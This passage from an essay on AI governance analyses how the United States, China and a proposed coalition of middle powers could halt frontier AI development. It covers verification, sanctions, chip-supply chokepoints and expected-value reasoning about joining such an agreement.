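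Vance and Bessent describe a stag hunt, in which each country would halt if it were sure the other would too. If they mean it, a Chinese halt that American inspectors could verify would meet their objection. It would not meet Trump's objection to regulation itself. It might not satisfy Bessent either, since he also wants American labs to stay ahead, and a halt would eventually end their lead. China could test American intentions without giving up much by offering inspections of one large data centre in exchange for inspections of an American one.

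If the United States still refused, China could use rare earths as leverage. So far each government has used economic pressure mainly to undo the other's latest measure. Sanctions achieve modest goals like this about half the time, but stopping the American AI industry would be a far larger goal. Scher and Thiergart describe an extreme scenario in which an American company builds an AI that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war unless the United States slows down. The United States gives in and accepts monitoring, which applies mostly to American data centres because the country owns about 80% of the world's AI chips. China may get older American models or a share of the economic gains.

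Scher and Thiergart offer this as a story rather than a forecast, and it requires an American president to believe that Beijing would risk its own destruction. Moving against Taiwan would be less suicidal for China. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Chinese leaders might do so if they thought American companies were close to AGI. A blockade would cut off the factories that make most American AI chips, but it could easily lead to the same war.

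American voters may change the US position sooner than any foreign government could. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They can pass laws on AI development, but Trump can veto them until January 2029. A treaty needs a president willing to sign it and a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

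### A coalition of middle powers

Most governments can neither win the AI race nor stop it alone. A middle power can ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower respects its independence after winning. A group of AI safety researchers calls this choice the "Vassal's Wager".

Backing its patron in the race instead of joining an agreement looks like a bad bet for a middle power. Suppose it puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and its patron's chance of winning at 70% if there is no catastrophe. On a scale where a kept agreement is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, it values life under its patron at 0.7 and life under the rival at 0.2. Backing the patron is then worth 0.8 × (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.44, less than half the value of a kept agreement. Many governments will back their patrons anyway, because no single middle power can bring about the agreement. If one country's membership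 raised the chance of success by 3 percentage points, joining would gain it about 0.017, and it might easily lose more than that by angering its patron.

In late 2025 the same researchers published a plan to get around this. Members would commit in advance, but the agreement would take effect only once they represented at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, members would give up very little. The European Union and Britain together would pass the GDP threshold, but they have only about 6% of the world's people, so the coalition would also need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Brazil.

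Once in force, the agreement would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. As a non-member crossed agreed lines in AI research, penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty at the same time, which would spread any retaliation across the group. In extreme cases they would also claim a right of self-defence, treating the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack. A superpower could escape these measures by accepting inspections and limits like those in MIRI's draft.

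The researchers hope that pressure on both superpowers would eventually turn them against each other. Each could gain by joining first, because the whole coalition would then press its isolated rival. In the earlier example of two equal rivals, each values racing at 0.8. A superpower that halted while its rival raced on would keep only a 5% chance of winning, worth 0.08, so it should join only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will follow or fail. If the coalition's penalties made racing worth 0.2 less, it would need to be only 57% sure.

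The remaining superpower would be harder to bring in because it would be racing alone. Staying out would be worth 1.52 to it before any penalties. If being stopped left it with 0.5, the coalition would need a 51% chance of stopping it, or a 22% chance combined with a penalty of 0.3. Those odds are hard to imagine against a nuclear power without the other superpower's help. They are conceivable with that help and with most of the chip supply chain in the coalition, so the tipping point depends heavily on who controls the chips.

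### What the chip countries could do

Four middle powers make things that neither the United States nor China can yet replace at the same quality and scale. Each of the four also depends on at least one of those two countries.

| Country | What it supplies | Why it would hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV lithography machines | The machines need American light sources, and American forces help defend Europe |
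| Taiwan | About 90% of the most advanced processors | It relies on American weapons against a Chinese invasion |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | It hosts about 28,500 American troops and sells heavily to China |
| Japan | Photoresists, wafers and machines used in advanced chipmaking | It hosts American forces and buys rare earths from China |

Acting together, they could stop almost all production of new frontier chips. But they have only about 7% of the world's GDP and less than 3% of its population, so they could not bring the agreement into force without many other members. A cutoff would hurt their own biggest companies immediately and the United States only gradually, because American firms would keep the chips they already have.

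Taiwan is the least likely to take part. Its chip industry gives the United States a reason to defend it, and it could lose the protection it needs most if it used that industry against the United States. The Netherlands has more freedom, but it has already seen how quickly a superpower can respond. In September 2025 its government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the country. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants within days, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

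### Whether the coalition would hold

The main objection to the plan is that the United States could break up the coalition by pressuring its members one at a time. It did something similar with tariffs. In July 2025 Japan, the European Union and South Korea each accepted a separate trade deal with a 15% American tariff on most goods, although they would have had more bargaining power together. The following month Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules disadvantaged American companies. An AI coalition would anger the US government much more than a digital tax.

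The researchers propose that members agree on the lines and penalties beforehand and act together, so that no country has to step forward alone. This would make it harder to blame one member for a penalty, but Washington could still single one out, or offer Japan an exemption that it denied to Germany. A common fund to compensate members that suffer retaliation would help, but even a large one could not replace American troops in South Korea.

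A superpower can also win countries over with technology. Emily Weinstein, a former US Commerce Department official quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), says China can offer models, and often the infrastructure to run them, free or at much lower cost. She worries that developing countries will come to depend on it. A middle-power coalition would need those same countries to reach its population threshold. An import ban on Chinese AI would require them to give up cheap services today for protection against a danger that many of their governments consider a much lower priority than poverty.

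The plan acknowledges the other large objection, that pressure may fail because a superpower that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage soon may accept even complete isolation for a few years. It therefore calls for the coalition to form early, while diplomacy and trade can still work, and warns that more extreme measures would probably be necessary later. But a coalition of middle powers could not credibly threaten a nuclear-armed superpower with any military measure, whatever rights it claims. Amodei writes in his September essay that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors across the industry, so little of that early period may be left.
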